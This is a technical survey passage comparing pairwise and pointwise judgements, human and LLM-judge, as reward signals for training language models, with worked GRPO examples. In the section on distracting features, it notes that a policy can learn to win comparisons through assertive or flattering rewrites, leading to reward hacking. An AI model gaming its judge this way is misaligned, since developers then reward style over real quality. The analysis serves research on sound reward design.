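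If people compared two responses by scoring each one independently and subtracting, the noise in a comparison would be 1.41 times the noise in a score, and comparing would have a 57% larger squared error. Comparing is therefore worthwhile only if it is a fair amount more precise than subtracting scores, and a slightly lower error rate in the table above may not be enough.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the true answers from groups of five workers on three of the tasks. Squared errors were about the same on spelling (0.36 for comparing and 0.35 for scoring), where the two formats had similar error rates. Comparing had a lower squared error on piano notes (0.44 against 0.51) and a much lower one on distances (0.17 against 0.33). Comparing also recovered the order of the items more accurately on all three tasks.

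The 2014 paper advises measuring the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one. Subjective tasks have no known answers, so a developer could instead ask people to repeat some judgements, although this would miss any bias that a person shows every time.

### Matched judgements of paintings and chatbot answers

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on subjective judgement in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. They had the same experts score and compare the same Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, judged 150 works on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The experts gave 3,750 ratings from 1 to 5 and made 45,900 comparisons.

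The experts agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone produces the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons kept their advantage when the team equalised the number of judgements, a necessary check because there were twelve times as many comparisons as ratings. The advantage also tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. This is more encouraging for comparison than the tagline result, though trained experts may share standards that ordinary readers of role-play do not.

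Ratings were still useful because comparisons within one kind of painting don't put different kinds on a common scale or show whether a painting is a 2 or a 4. Zhao and colleagues therefore ordered the paintings mainly by the comparisons and set the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two methods of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale with these anchors and 0.28 points without them.

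Comparing and scoring often give different results for chatbot answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected human ratings from 1 to 7 and human comparisons for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. The two formats gave different results for 59% of pairs. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, with ties more common in the ratings. In the remaining 14%, the two formats produced opposite winners.

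Some of this is probably ordinary inconsistency. When Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's preferences with the majority view of three others, agreement was only 63%, counting a half match when only one side called a tie. But people may also look for different things in each format. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions.

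This difference can affect how well a trained model appears to perform. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons made by GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. An experiment that both trains and evaluates with comparisons may therefore overstate the benefit of training on comparisons.

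### Human evaluation of conversations

Dialogue researchers debated these formats well before language models became widely used. In the late 2010s, they commonly had people either chat with a bot and rate it on a four- or five-point scale, or compare two possible replies at a single turn. The ratings varied with each person's standards, and comparing single replies could miss faults such as repetition.

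*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) proposed showing people two complete conversations side by side and asking which speaker was better. On one set of chatbots, this method found significant differences in eight of ten pairings, while earlier ratings had found them in six. The ratings came from a different study, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference. Agreement also varied with the wording of the question. About 87% of annotators agreed when asked which speaker was interesting and which was boring, but only 71% when asked who they would rather talk to for fun. Li and colleagues also found no cycles among seven chatbots and a human in judgments of how engaging they were, which suggests that average preferences between whole systems can be quite orderly.

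A larger test did not clearly favor either comparing or scoring. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, with three variants they expected to be worse. The table shows how often BlenderBot won on the question of which partner people would prefer for a long conversation. For the rating methods, the team estimated win rates by repeatedly drawing ratings of the two models and checking which was higher.

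| How the weaker model differed | Compare replies each turn | Compare whole conversations | Rate each turn | Rate whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Far fewer parameters | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Comparison was much better than rating at detecting the difference in length, and comparing replies turn by turn was best at identifying a model that had not learned to converse. Ratings were slightly better at distinguishing a large model from a small one. Ratings also varied from day to day, so the team had to collect them for all the models at the same time.

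The length result also points to a possible drawback of comparison. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing two responses together makes a difference in length more obvious. If longer replies are not better, drawing attention to length will make judgments more consistent but less useful, and training on them could make a model wordier.

These chatbots were far weaker than current models. A recent study of emotional conversations, *AttuneBench* (2026), shows that comparison does not guarantee agreement. Pairs of raters agreed on the better response 57.6% of the time on average, but agreed on a separate yes-or-no label 74.6% of the time. Two of the three raters agreed with each other on the winners no more often than chance would predict. The raters were judging different things in the two tasks, so this isn't a fair test of formats. The results do suggest that people can differ a lot over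 which emotional response they prefer, and a more precise format would only record those differences more accurately.

### Identical preferences can hide different priorities

Comparisons can also leave out something important when one person judges every response and is perfectly consistent.

Suppose a developer must choose between two role-play policies, P and Q, and tests them on 100 prompts. On 90 prompts, P's reply is slightly wittier. On the other 10, only P breaks character. A reader who compares the replies prefers P 90 times and Q 10 times.

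If staying in character is worth five times as much to this reader as a slightly wittier reply, P has an advantage of 90 units on the first group of prompts and Q has an advantage of 50 on the second, so P is the better policy. If it is worth twenty times as much, Q's advantage rises to 200 while P's stays at 90, so Q is better. The reader would pick the same winner in every comparison in both cases, so repeating the comparisons would not show which policy is better.

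Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training algorithm can always choose the best available policy if it is given only which response is better. Their proof uses two policies, each better than the other on one of two prompts, and two possible sets of priorities. Both sets rank the responses to each prompt the same way but differ on which prompt matters more. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases and must choose the same policy, so it will be wrong in one of them.

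Trade-offs like this occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell.

Whitfill and Slocum object to measuring the strength of a preference by how often people make the same choice. A defender of Bradley-Terry could propose this measure because people choose less consistently when a difference is small. But in Whitfill and Slocum's examples, nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The frequencies would be almost equal, although the second improvement matters far more. Preference datasets also typically contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the frequency can't be measured.

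Scores out of five do not solve the problem either, because a rise from 1 to 2 may not represent as much improvement as a rise from 4 to 5, and a one-point rise may not mean the same thing on two different prompts.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum suggest measuring preference strength in money, using a method from economics called willingness to pay. Their labelers saw two responses, put the better one on top, and entered the most they would hypothetically pay to get it instead of the worse one. For some of the data, labelers expressed each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement.

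Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that each one took about 6–10% longer than a plain preference. One labeler gave a score of 6.34 to the improvement from an error message to a proper answer about data structures. The improvement from a casual explanation of "nuclear family" to a more formal and informative one received 0.13. On a small shared set, the labelers' answers matched about 67% of the time.

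A labeler who sees both responses and puts a value on the difference between them is still making a comparison. This format records the strength of a preference without requiring the labeler to place a single response on an absolute scale. It therefore supports criticism of plain preferences, which don't record strength, more than it supports pointwise scoring.

To train on the data, Whitfill and Slocum changed the DPO loss. Writing r̂ for the expression that DPO uses in place of a reward, and w for the stated value of the improvement, the new loss is

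( r̂(better response) − r̂(worse response) − w )².

The required difference in reward therefore increases with the value of the improvement. Three experiments compared this method with ordinary DPO.

The most direct test used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which policy they preferred overall. The new method favoured the preferred policy in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. This supports the basic argument, though on a very small problem.

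In a simulation that used a reward model's scores as the true values, the new method achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. This is not very surprising, because the new method received the exact size of each difference in score, while DPO received only which response scored higher.

Training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the real judgements gave mixed results. The new method favoured the response that labelers preferred in 51.6% of held-out pairs and DPO did so in 51.1%, both barely better than chance. With more weight given to pairs with a higher stated value, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. But DPO did better on pairs where Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the improvement to be mainly in style, with 66.7% against 55.6%. Labelers in this dataset may have placed little value on style, whereas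 it is much of what readers care about in role-play. The figures also changed sharply with β, the setting that controls drift from the reference model. At β = 0.01 the new method reached 65.0% on all held-out pairs and DPO reached 50.0%, while at β = 0.25 both fell to 34.0%.

Developers could collect some information about the strength of preferences with less effort. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces the improvised margins used in some reward models with a statistical model fitted to the graded answers that some labelers already give. *ResponseRank* (2025) tries to infer strength from indirect signals, such as how long a labeler took to choose.

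Collecting data on preference strength helps only if the training algorithm preserves that information. Standard GRPO rescales rewards within each response group, so a developer who used it to train on willingness-to-pay data would keep the relative sizes of the differences within each prompt but lose the information about which prompts matter most.

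## Do language-model judges give a better signal when they compare?

In most recent experiments on subjective tasks, an LLM judge supplies the rewards, and GRPO's rescaling can turn small errors in the judge's scores into large updates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *ArenaRL* that as a policy improves, its responses to a prompt become more alike, and a judge that reads them one at a time may give them all between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to quality, and on one example prompt they found this noise was about as large as the spread of scores within the group. GRPO then divides by that small spread, which magnifies the noise.

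### How division magnifies noise

Suppose the policy writes four good replies to Marta's prompt, W to Z, whose true qualities differ in steps of 0.01. The judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. One set of scores might look like this:

| Reply | True quality | Advantage from true quality | Judge's score | Advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.83 | +1.34 | 0.77 | −1.12 |
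| X | 0.82 | +0.45 | 0.85 | +0.87 |
| Y | 0.81 | −0.45 | 0.86 | +1.12 |
| Z | 0.80 | −1.34 | 0.78 | −0.87 |

The update pushes the policy away from W, the best reply, more strongly than from any other. This is an unlucky draw but not a rare one. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the situation in general. If a reply's true quality is Δ above the group mean, the judge's errors are independent and bell-shaped with standard deviation σ, and the group has G replies, then

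P(advantage has the right sign) = Φ( Δ / (σ · √(1 − 1/G)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For W, Δ is 0.015 and the formula gives 64%, so the update pushes the best reply the wrong way 36% of the time. On average, only about 6% of the variance in the scores of such a group comes from real differences in quality.

In a second group, the replies have true qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the same judge would almost always order them correctly. But GRPO gives the two groups equal weight, because the squared advantages in a group add up to the number of replies unless all the scores are tied. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, a typical advantage in the close group would be about a fifth as large as in the spread-out one.

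Developers can therefore reduce the problem by leaving out the division, without using comparisons. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved both the quality and variety of responses when the reward came from a Bradley-Terry style model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division.

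Leaving out the division makes a wrong push smaller but doesn't correct it. Ranking the replies still magnifies small differences, because ranks are equally spaced no matter how close the replies are. Comparison helps only if the judge orders close replies more accurately when it sees them together. In the example, separate scores put W above Z 66% of the time and W above X 56% of the time, so a judge that compares replies would have to exceed those rates.

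### Ties that hide a preference

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides the best evidence that judges can give a better signal when they compare. The study took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four responses from Llama models, and had GPT-5 score every response from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs tied, compared with 16% under the reference scores that came with the data. Picking the response that GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have given.

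A common check, the correlation between a judge's scores and reference scores across all responses, can hide weaker agreement among responses to the same prompt. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.47 across all responses but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the agreement was about which prompts had good responses overall. GRPO can't use that part because it subtracts each group's mean score.

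Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly, with a tie allowed, and ties fell from 60% to 4%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference favoured one response. GPT-5 chose a winner in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66% for pairs with similar reference scores to 94% for pairs whose reference scores were far apart. GPT-5 could evidently tell apart many responses that had received the same score.

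A tie does less harm to training than an error, because it reinforces both responses equally, while an error favours the worse one. At 78.5% accuracy, there are between three and four right decisions for every wrong one, so replacing ties with decisions is worthwhile if the errors are random.

Other results in the same paper favour scoring. When GPT-4.1-mini chose among four responses on 100 prompts, it achieved 12% of the possible improvement by comparing all six pairs and 26% by scoring. GPT-5 achieved 69% by comparing and 80% by scoring on 40 prompts. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, but choosing among four responses is closer to what training requires than judging an isolated pair. Landesberg did not train a model with either format.

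*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges on a task with a known reward, and both were more accurate when comparing items than when scoring them. The stronger judge ranked items better than the weaker one but scored them worse, because it gave so many items a 0 or a 9 that half of its pairs tied.

### Features that distract a comparing judge

If a judge's errors have a common cause, the policy can learn to exploit it. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues looked for such causes in four open-weight judges with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions. They then told OpenAI's o3-mini to make the losing answer sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its factual claims, even incorrect ones.

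In about 35% of comparisons, the judges switched to the previously losing answer after the rewrite. When they scored the answers separately, the ranking reversed in only about 9% of cases. Larger judges did not clearly switch less often. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model switched in 38% of comparisons, and its 3-billion-parameter model in 33%. The team combined judgements from both presentation orders, so a simple preference for one position is unlikely to explain the difference between comparing and scoring.

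A switch is not necessarily a mistake, since a more confident answer may be better. Scores that rarely change after a rewrite might also miss real improvements. Tripathi and colleagues addressed both points with another dataset, in which each prompt had three formatting instructions that a program could check. They told the judges to consider only those instructions. When both responses followed all three, the correct verdict was a tie. The judges tied 85–93% of these pairs when scoring but only 2–7% when comparing. The team also made responses that broke instructions sound more assertive. Comparison then became much less accurate, especially when the response broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scoring hardly changed.

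This is a serious concern for training because if an assertive tone wins extra comparisons, each update makes that tone more likely, and the errors accumulate and lead to reward hacking. In role-play, however, it is harder to say what counts as a distraction, since an assertive tone suits Marta but would be a fault in a timid character.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) also found in *The Comparative Trap* that the better format depends on the responses. They tested judges on ordinary MT-Bench pairs and on deceptive pairs, where one response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

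| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing | Deceptive pairs, scoring | Deceptive pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

Comparing worked better on ordinary pairs and scoring worked better on deceptive ones, although the difference on deceptive pairs was only two points for GPT-4o, the strongest judge. The team used finely graded scores, which rarely tie, on deceptive pairs, but plain whole-number scores on ordinary pairs. Scoring might have done better on ordinary pairs if the team had used finely graded scores there too.

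Jeong and colleagues read the explanations that judges gave for 100 wrong pairwise decisions. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but still chose it. To fix this, they have the judge assess each response alone, then read both assessments before comparing. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on deceptive pairs from 68% to 78%, the same accuracy as scoring, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67% to 64%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed on either. The judge can reuse an assessment in every comparison that involves the same response, so a group of 16 responses would need only 16 extra calls.

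### Repeating the same judgement

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested whether judges give the same verdict when they repeat a judgment. The study used two good responses to each of 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared each pair 50 times, in random order, and scored each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of comparisons went against the judge's own majority verdict, and on 28% of questions the share was more than a fifth.

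The two sets of responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that making a judge pick a winner can create a preference where there is little evidence of a difference in quality.

The significance test gives only limited support to this conclusion because it tests whether one set of responses scored higher across all 29 questions. The result could be non-significant even if every question had a clear winner, if the wins were split between the two sets. A single score varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. The mean gap on a question was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, or roughly one and a half to three standard errors, so some of these differences are probably real.

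Training usually relies on one or a few judgements of each response, and with so few, the scores look less repeatable than the comparisons. With a gap of 0.19 to 0.36 points between the average scores and noise of 0.6, a single score for each response would match the order of the averages only about 59% to 66% of the time. A single comparison matched the majority verdict about 86% of the time. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust any single judgement of two close responses, but little reason to prefer scoring. Both judges were also quite consistent on role-play, where less than 5% of comparisons went against the majority, though the study had only two role-play questions.

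Random errors partly cancel when the judge compares a response with many others, such as the other 15 in a group of 16. Developers can also make the judge less random by setting its temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely word at each step. This cut the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but it doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

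### Position bias and swapping the order

Position bias varies greatly between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 50% when judges saw every pair in both orders. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdicts when the responses swapped places.

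Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. These models are attractive for training because they cost 37 times less than the 2026 LLM judges. But all eight changed verdicts when the answers swapped places, and emotional language affected them even more. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, which would be a serious weakness in role-play.

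The position test used pairs in which one answer was meant to be better, but the responses in a group can be much closer. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of the same news articles. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, so the team equalised the lengths. The equalised summaries were very similar in content, and when the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't distinguish the summaries by quality. The 2026 models above are newer than these four judges and might do better on the same pairs.

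The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and treat disagreement as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and brings back some of the ties that comparison was supposed to avoid. It also misses some random errors, since a judge that chose at random would still agree with itself on half of all pairs. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65% by letting the judge answer "equal" and having it assess each criterion before giving a verdict.

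Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders preserves more information than treating disagreement as a tie. Suppose a judge gives reply W a 90% chance of being better than X when W comes first and a 40% chance when W comes second. The two verdicts disagree, so the usual rule records a tie, but the average is 65%, a mild preference for W. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* using Llama-3.1-8B, a small judge with a strong position bias. Averaging before choosing a winner, instead of combining two separate verdicts, raised its accuracy on the RewardBench test from 56.7% to 73.1%.

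Averaging the two orders also weakens the preferences of a judge with a strong position bias. Suppose quality alone would give W log-odds of 0.5 over X, a 62% chance, and coming first adds 2 to a reply's log-odds. The judge then gives W a 92% chance in one order and 18% in the other, which average to 55%. *OSCAR* (2026) found this effect in real judges. After averaging, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity to quality was 54% of the value obtained by correcting for position directly. GRPO's division could undo a uniform weakening, but it would also magnify any remaining noise.

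Scoring also has an order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that a judge's score can depend on the order in which the prompt lists the available scores. The remedy is to repeat the judgement so that each score appears equally often in each position.

### Scores from the judgement distribution

Developers can also break many ties in pointwise scoring without comparing responses. Before an LLM judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. Developers normally see only the written score, which is often the most likely one, but they can instead take the mean of all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

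Suppose the judge gives these probabilities to two lighthouse replies:

| Reply | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5% | 60% | 35% | 4 | 4.3 |
| Z | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.7 |

A judge's most likely scores for two responses can tie while its mean scores favour one of them. Wang and colleagues found that the mean was more accurate than the most likely judgement in 92 of 120 tests, which covered both scoring and comparing. When GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on RewardBench, the means picked the right response 72% of the time. A finer scale did not reduce GPT-4o's ties, which were slightly more common on a scale of 1 to 99 than on a scale of 1 to 9.

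Using the mean instead of the most likely judgement removes a good part of the advantage of comparison. With the most likely judgement and no written reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0% when scoring and 89.7% when comparing. With the mean, it was 88.0% and 90.5%. Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% when scoring, but at best 74.2% when choosing between two responses. Many RewardBench questions have a correct answer, so the gap may differ on purely subjective tasks. *TrustJudge* (2025) also reports that probability-weighted scoring and a more careful treatment of ties made scores more consistent with comparisons and reduced cycles.

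The mean is less useful if the judge explains its reasoning before giving a score, because the explanation largely settles the score and the probabilities cluster around it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, explanations cut the spread of GPT-4o's score distribution by more than half and often lowered accuracy.

A developer can instead average several separate scores, which doesn't require seeing the probabilities. Landesberg had GPT-5 score each response five times on 500 prompts. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy in picking the best response rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In the example of replies W to Z, averaging five independent scores would raise the chance of putting W above Z from 66% to 83%. That would take 20 calls to the judge, while comparing all six pairs in both orders would take 12. For a group of 16 replies, scoring would take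 fewer calls than comparing, 80 against 240.

### When each format is safer

Comparison is safer when the responses are close in quality, the judge is a strong model, and the differences it detects are the ones the developer cares about. *EvoRS* (2026) likewise describes comparison as often more stable for subtle differences, though more expensive and sensitive to the order of the responses. Role-play often meets these conditions. Ye and colleagues found that scores for role-play replies agreed better with human ratings when the judge saw the whole group than when it scored each reply separately.

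Scoring is safer when a response can fail outright, for example by breaking character or ignoring an instruction, because an attractive style is less likely to hide the failure. It is also safer with a small judge, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and when the policy has started to win comparisons through a habit such as flattery. Developers can use scores to reject failed responses and comparisons to rank the rest.

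Before training, developers can test both formats by having people compare replies from the policy's own response groups and checking which format agrees with their choices more often. They could also rewrite some of the losing replies in a more assertive or emotional tone to see whether the judge's verdict changes. These tests are worth repeating during training because the replies may become more alike and the policy may develop new patterns that the judge rewards.

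## How are comparisons turned into an update of the model?

A judge that compares replies gives verdicts such as "A is better than B", but GRPO needs a numerical advantage for each reply. Developers have to decide which replies the judge should compare and how to convert its verdicts into advantages. These choices matter because the same verdicts can raise a reply's advantage under one method and lower it under another.

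If the judge always ranks the four lighthouse replies A, B, C, D, whatever order they are presented in, any differences between the resulting advantages come from the method, not the judge.

### Subtracting one score from another

Wu and colleagues' Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) uses the difference between two replies' separate scores, so it doesn't need a judge that compares the replies.

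The method starts from the standard policy gradient, which adds up r(y) · ∇π(y) over all responses y. Here ∇π(y) is the change in the model's parameters that makes y more probable. Subtracting the policy's average reward from every r(y) reduces noise without changing the result. That average is itself a sum over responses, so Wu and colleagues can rewrite the gradient as a sum over pairs:

Σ over y₁ and y₂ of ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) · π(y₂) · ∇π(y₁).

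For two replies that the current policy has just written, the update becomes

½ · ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) · ∇ log( π(y₁) / π(y₂) ).

The update makes the higher-scoring reply more likely relative to the other, in proportion to the gap between their scores. In the fitted scores used earlier, A (1.31) and D (−0.40) differ by 1.71, while A and B (1.12) differ by only 0.19.

Wu and colleagues designed P3O to avoid PPO's sensitivity to a constant added to every response's reward. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference, δ(x), depends only on the prompt x. They prove that replacing a reward function with an equivalent one does not change the update made by P3O or DPO, but does change PPO's update if its value model starts from the same parameters in both cases.

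If PPO's value model predicts a reward of 0.75 for Marta's prompt, the advantages in the simplest version of PPO are +0.56 for A and −1.15 for D. An equivalent reward model might score every reply ten points higher. Until the value model learns to predict these higher rewards, A's advantage is +10.56 and D's is +8.85, so training strongly reinforces D even though it is the worst reply.

This is a good argument against PPO, but it doesn't favour pairwise updates over GRPO, which is also unaffected by δ(x). If P3O's reward differences are added up over every pair in a group, the total for reply i is G · (rᵢ − mean), where G is the size of the group. For newly written replies, P3O is therefore equivalent to GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. In Wu and colleagues' tests on general assistant questions, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57% of the time. That supports relative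 rewards in general, but both methods used a reward model that scored one answer at a time.

### Random pairs

Cao and colleagues do use a judge that compares replies. Their method, PPR-GDE (from "pairwise preference reward" and "group-based diversity enhancement"), splits the response group at random into separate pairs. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order. If the same reply wins both times, the rewards are

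winner: γ · (length of the shortest winner in the group) / (winner's own length)

loser: −γ,

where γ is a positive constant. A winner twice as long as the shortest winner gets half the reward, which discourages long-windedness. If the two verdicts disagree, the pair counts as a tie and both replies drop out of the update. GRPO's formula then normalises the rewards of the remaining replies.

Suppose γ is 1 and the random draw pairs A with B and C with D. A and C win. A has 15 words and C has 13, so A gets 13/15, or 0.87, and C gets 1. B and D each get −1. The advantages are +0.93 for A, +1.07 for C and −1.00 for both B and D. The update raises C more than A, and it lowers the second-best reply, B, as much as the worst one, D. This happens without any mistake by the judge, because B was paired with the best reply and C with the worst.

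Such accidents average out over many prompts. Four replies can be paired in three ways. A wins in all three, B in two, C in one and D in none, so ignoring length, their average rewards are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, which is the right order. But the pairing itself adds noise, since B gets a negative reward a third of the time even with a perfect judge.

Ties can distort the update too. If the judge reversed its verdict on C and D, only A and B would remain, with advantages of +1 and −1. The update would make B less likely but leave D, which is worse, unchanged. Because Cao and colleagues average over the remaining replies, A and B would each get half the weight in the update instead of a quarter. Keeping C and D in the group with a reward of zero would make the update from A and B about 30% weaker.

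Cao and colleagues also add a bonus for variety before normalising. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the bonus depends on how far the reply lies from the centre of its subgroup. The most unusual reply scores 1 and the least unusual scores 0, and this score is multiplied by a weight λ. If the replies are all about equally unusual, none gets a bonus. If λ is no larger than γ, the bonus can't lift a loser above a winner, because a winner's total is positive and a loser's is at most zero.

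### A random reference reply

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an Alibaba study of creative writing, uses a method called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO). It compares every reply in a group with a reference reply picked at random from that group. The judge writes its own criteria and a critique, then scores both replies from 0 to 10. A reply gets an advantage of +1 if it outscores the reference in every vote, and −1 otherwise. The margin doesn't affect the advantage, so a win of 7.1 to 7.0 counts as much as one of 9 to 3.

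The advantages for the lighthouse replies depend on which one serves as the reference:

| Reference | A | B | C | D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |

The reference gets −1 because it can't beat itself. When A is the reference, every reply gets −1, so the scores don't show which reply is better. Jia and colleagues therefore discard a prompt if the group's mean score is further than 0.6 from zero, which removes only the first row here. Over the other three rows, the replies average 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, the same as with random pairs.

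The filter can waste a lot of computation. With 16 replies in a strict order, it discards the prompt whenever the reference is one of the best four or the worst three, which happens 44% of the time. By then the policy has already written the replies and the judge has compared them.

Jia and colleagues also considered using the best reply from an earlier round of training as the reference, but found it unsuitable because the policy soon surpassed it. A reference drawn at random from the current group improves along with the policy.

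The BRPO paper says that the method's advantages have an expected value of zero and need no normalisation. This is true on average if the judge ranks the replies without ties. The mean over all four rows is −0.25, because the reference always gets −1, but the filter removes the first row and the mean of the other three is zero.

Ties break this balance, because a tied reply gets −1. Suppose the judge can't separate B from C. With either as the reference, only A gets +1, and the mean over the remaining three rows falls to −0.17. More generally, if a share t of comparisons are ties, the mean before filtering is

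−( 1 + (G − 1) · t ) / G.

With 16 replies and 20% ties, it is −0.25. Extra votes can make the problem worse, because a reply must win all of them to beat the reference. If the judge guesses at random, a reply beats the reference half the time with one vote and a quarter of the time with two.

A constant shift in the advantages adds noise, but its effect cancels on average because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one. A more serious problem is that some replies tie more often than others, and each tie counts as −1. A reply that wins 40% of its comparisons, ties 20% and loses 40% averages −0.2, while one that wins half and loses half averages zero, though both win as often as they lose. Giving zero for ties, and for the reference itself, would solve both problems. Jia and colleagues leave open whether inconsistent votes should earn 0 or −1.

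### Every pair, or a tournament

The most thorough method is to compare every pair and use each reply's win rate as its reward. The lighthouse replies win 3, 2, 1 and 0 of their three comparisons, so their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. GRPO's formula turns these into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as those from the rank points earlier. Random pairs and a random reference estimate the same win rates with fewer comparisons, which is why both gave equally spaced averages.

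ArenaRL uses this method as a standard for testing methods that need less compute. Its judge scores both replies in a pair, once in each order, and each reply's two scores are added together. If A leads B by 8 to 6 in one order and trails by 7 to 7.5 in the other, A wins by 15 to 13.5. Cao and colleagues would call that pair a tie and discard both replies.

Showing the judge each pair in only one order would halve the number of judgments. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tested this in training runs for image generation. The judge chose the image it saw first 62.5% of the time. As a result, the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last, although an image's place in the group had nothing to do with its content. When the judge saw each pair in both orders, the average stayed at 0.50 across the group, and the trained models finished 3.84 points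 ahead of those trained with one order. The paper treats this lead as consistent with position bias adding noise to the advantages, but not as proof that the noise caused it.

The larger problem is the number of pairs to compare. *IRPM* (2026) avoids this by using pairwise data to train a judge that scores each response alone. Zhang and colleagues keep the comparisons but arrange them as a knockout tournament.

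They first need a rough order, or seeding. One member of the group is the anchor, the reply the policy writes when it always chooses the most likely next word. The judge compares each of the others with it. Suppose C is the anchor, which is plausible for the flattest of the good replies. The judge compares A, B and D with C, and the scores from these comparisons put the four in the order A, B, C, D. (C's own score is its average over the three.)

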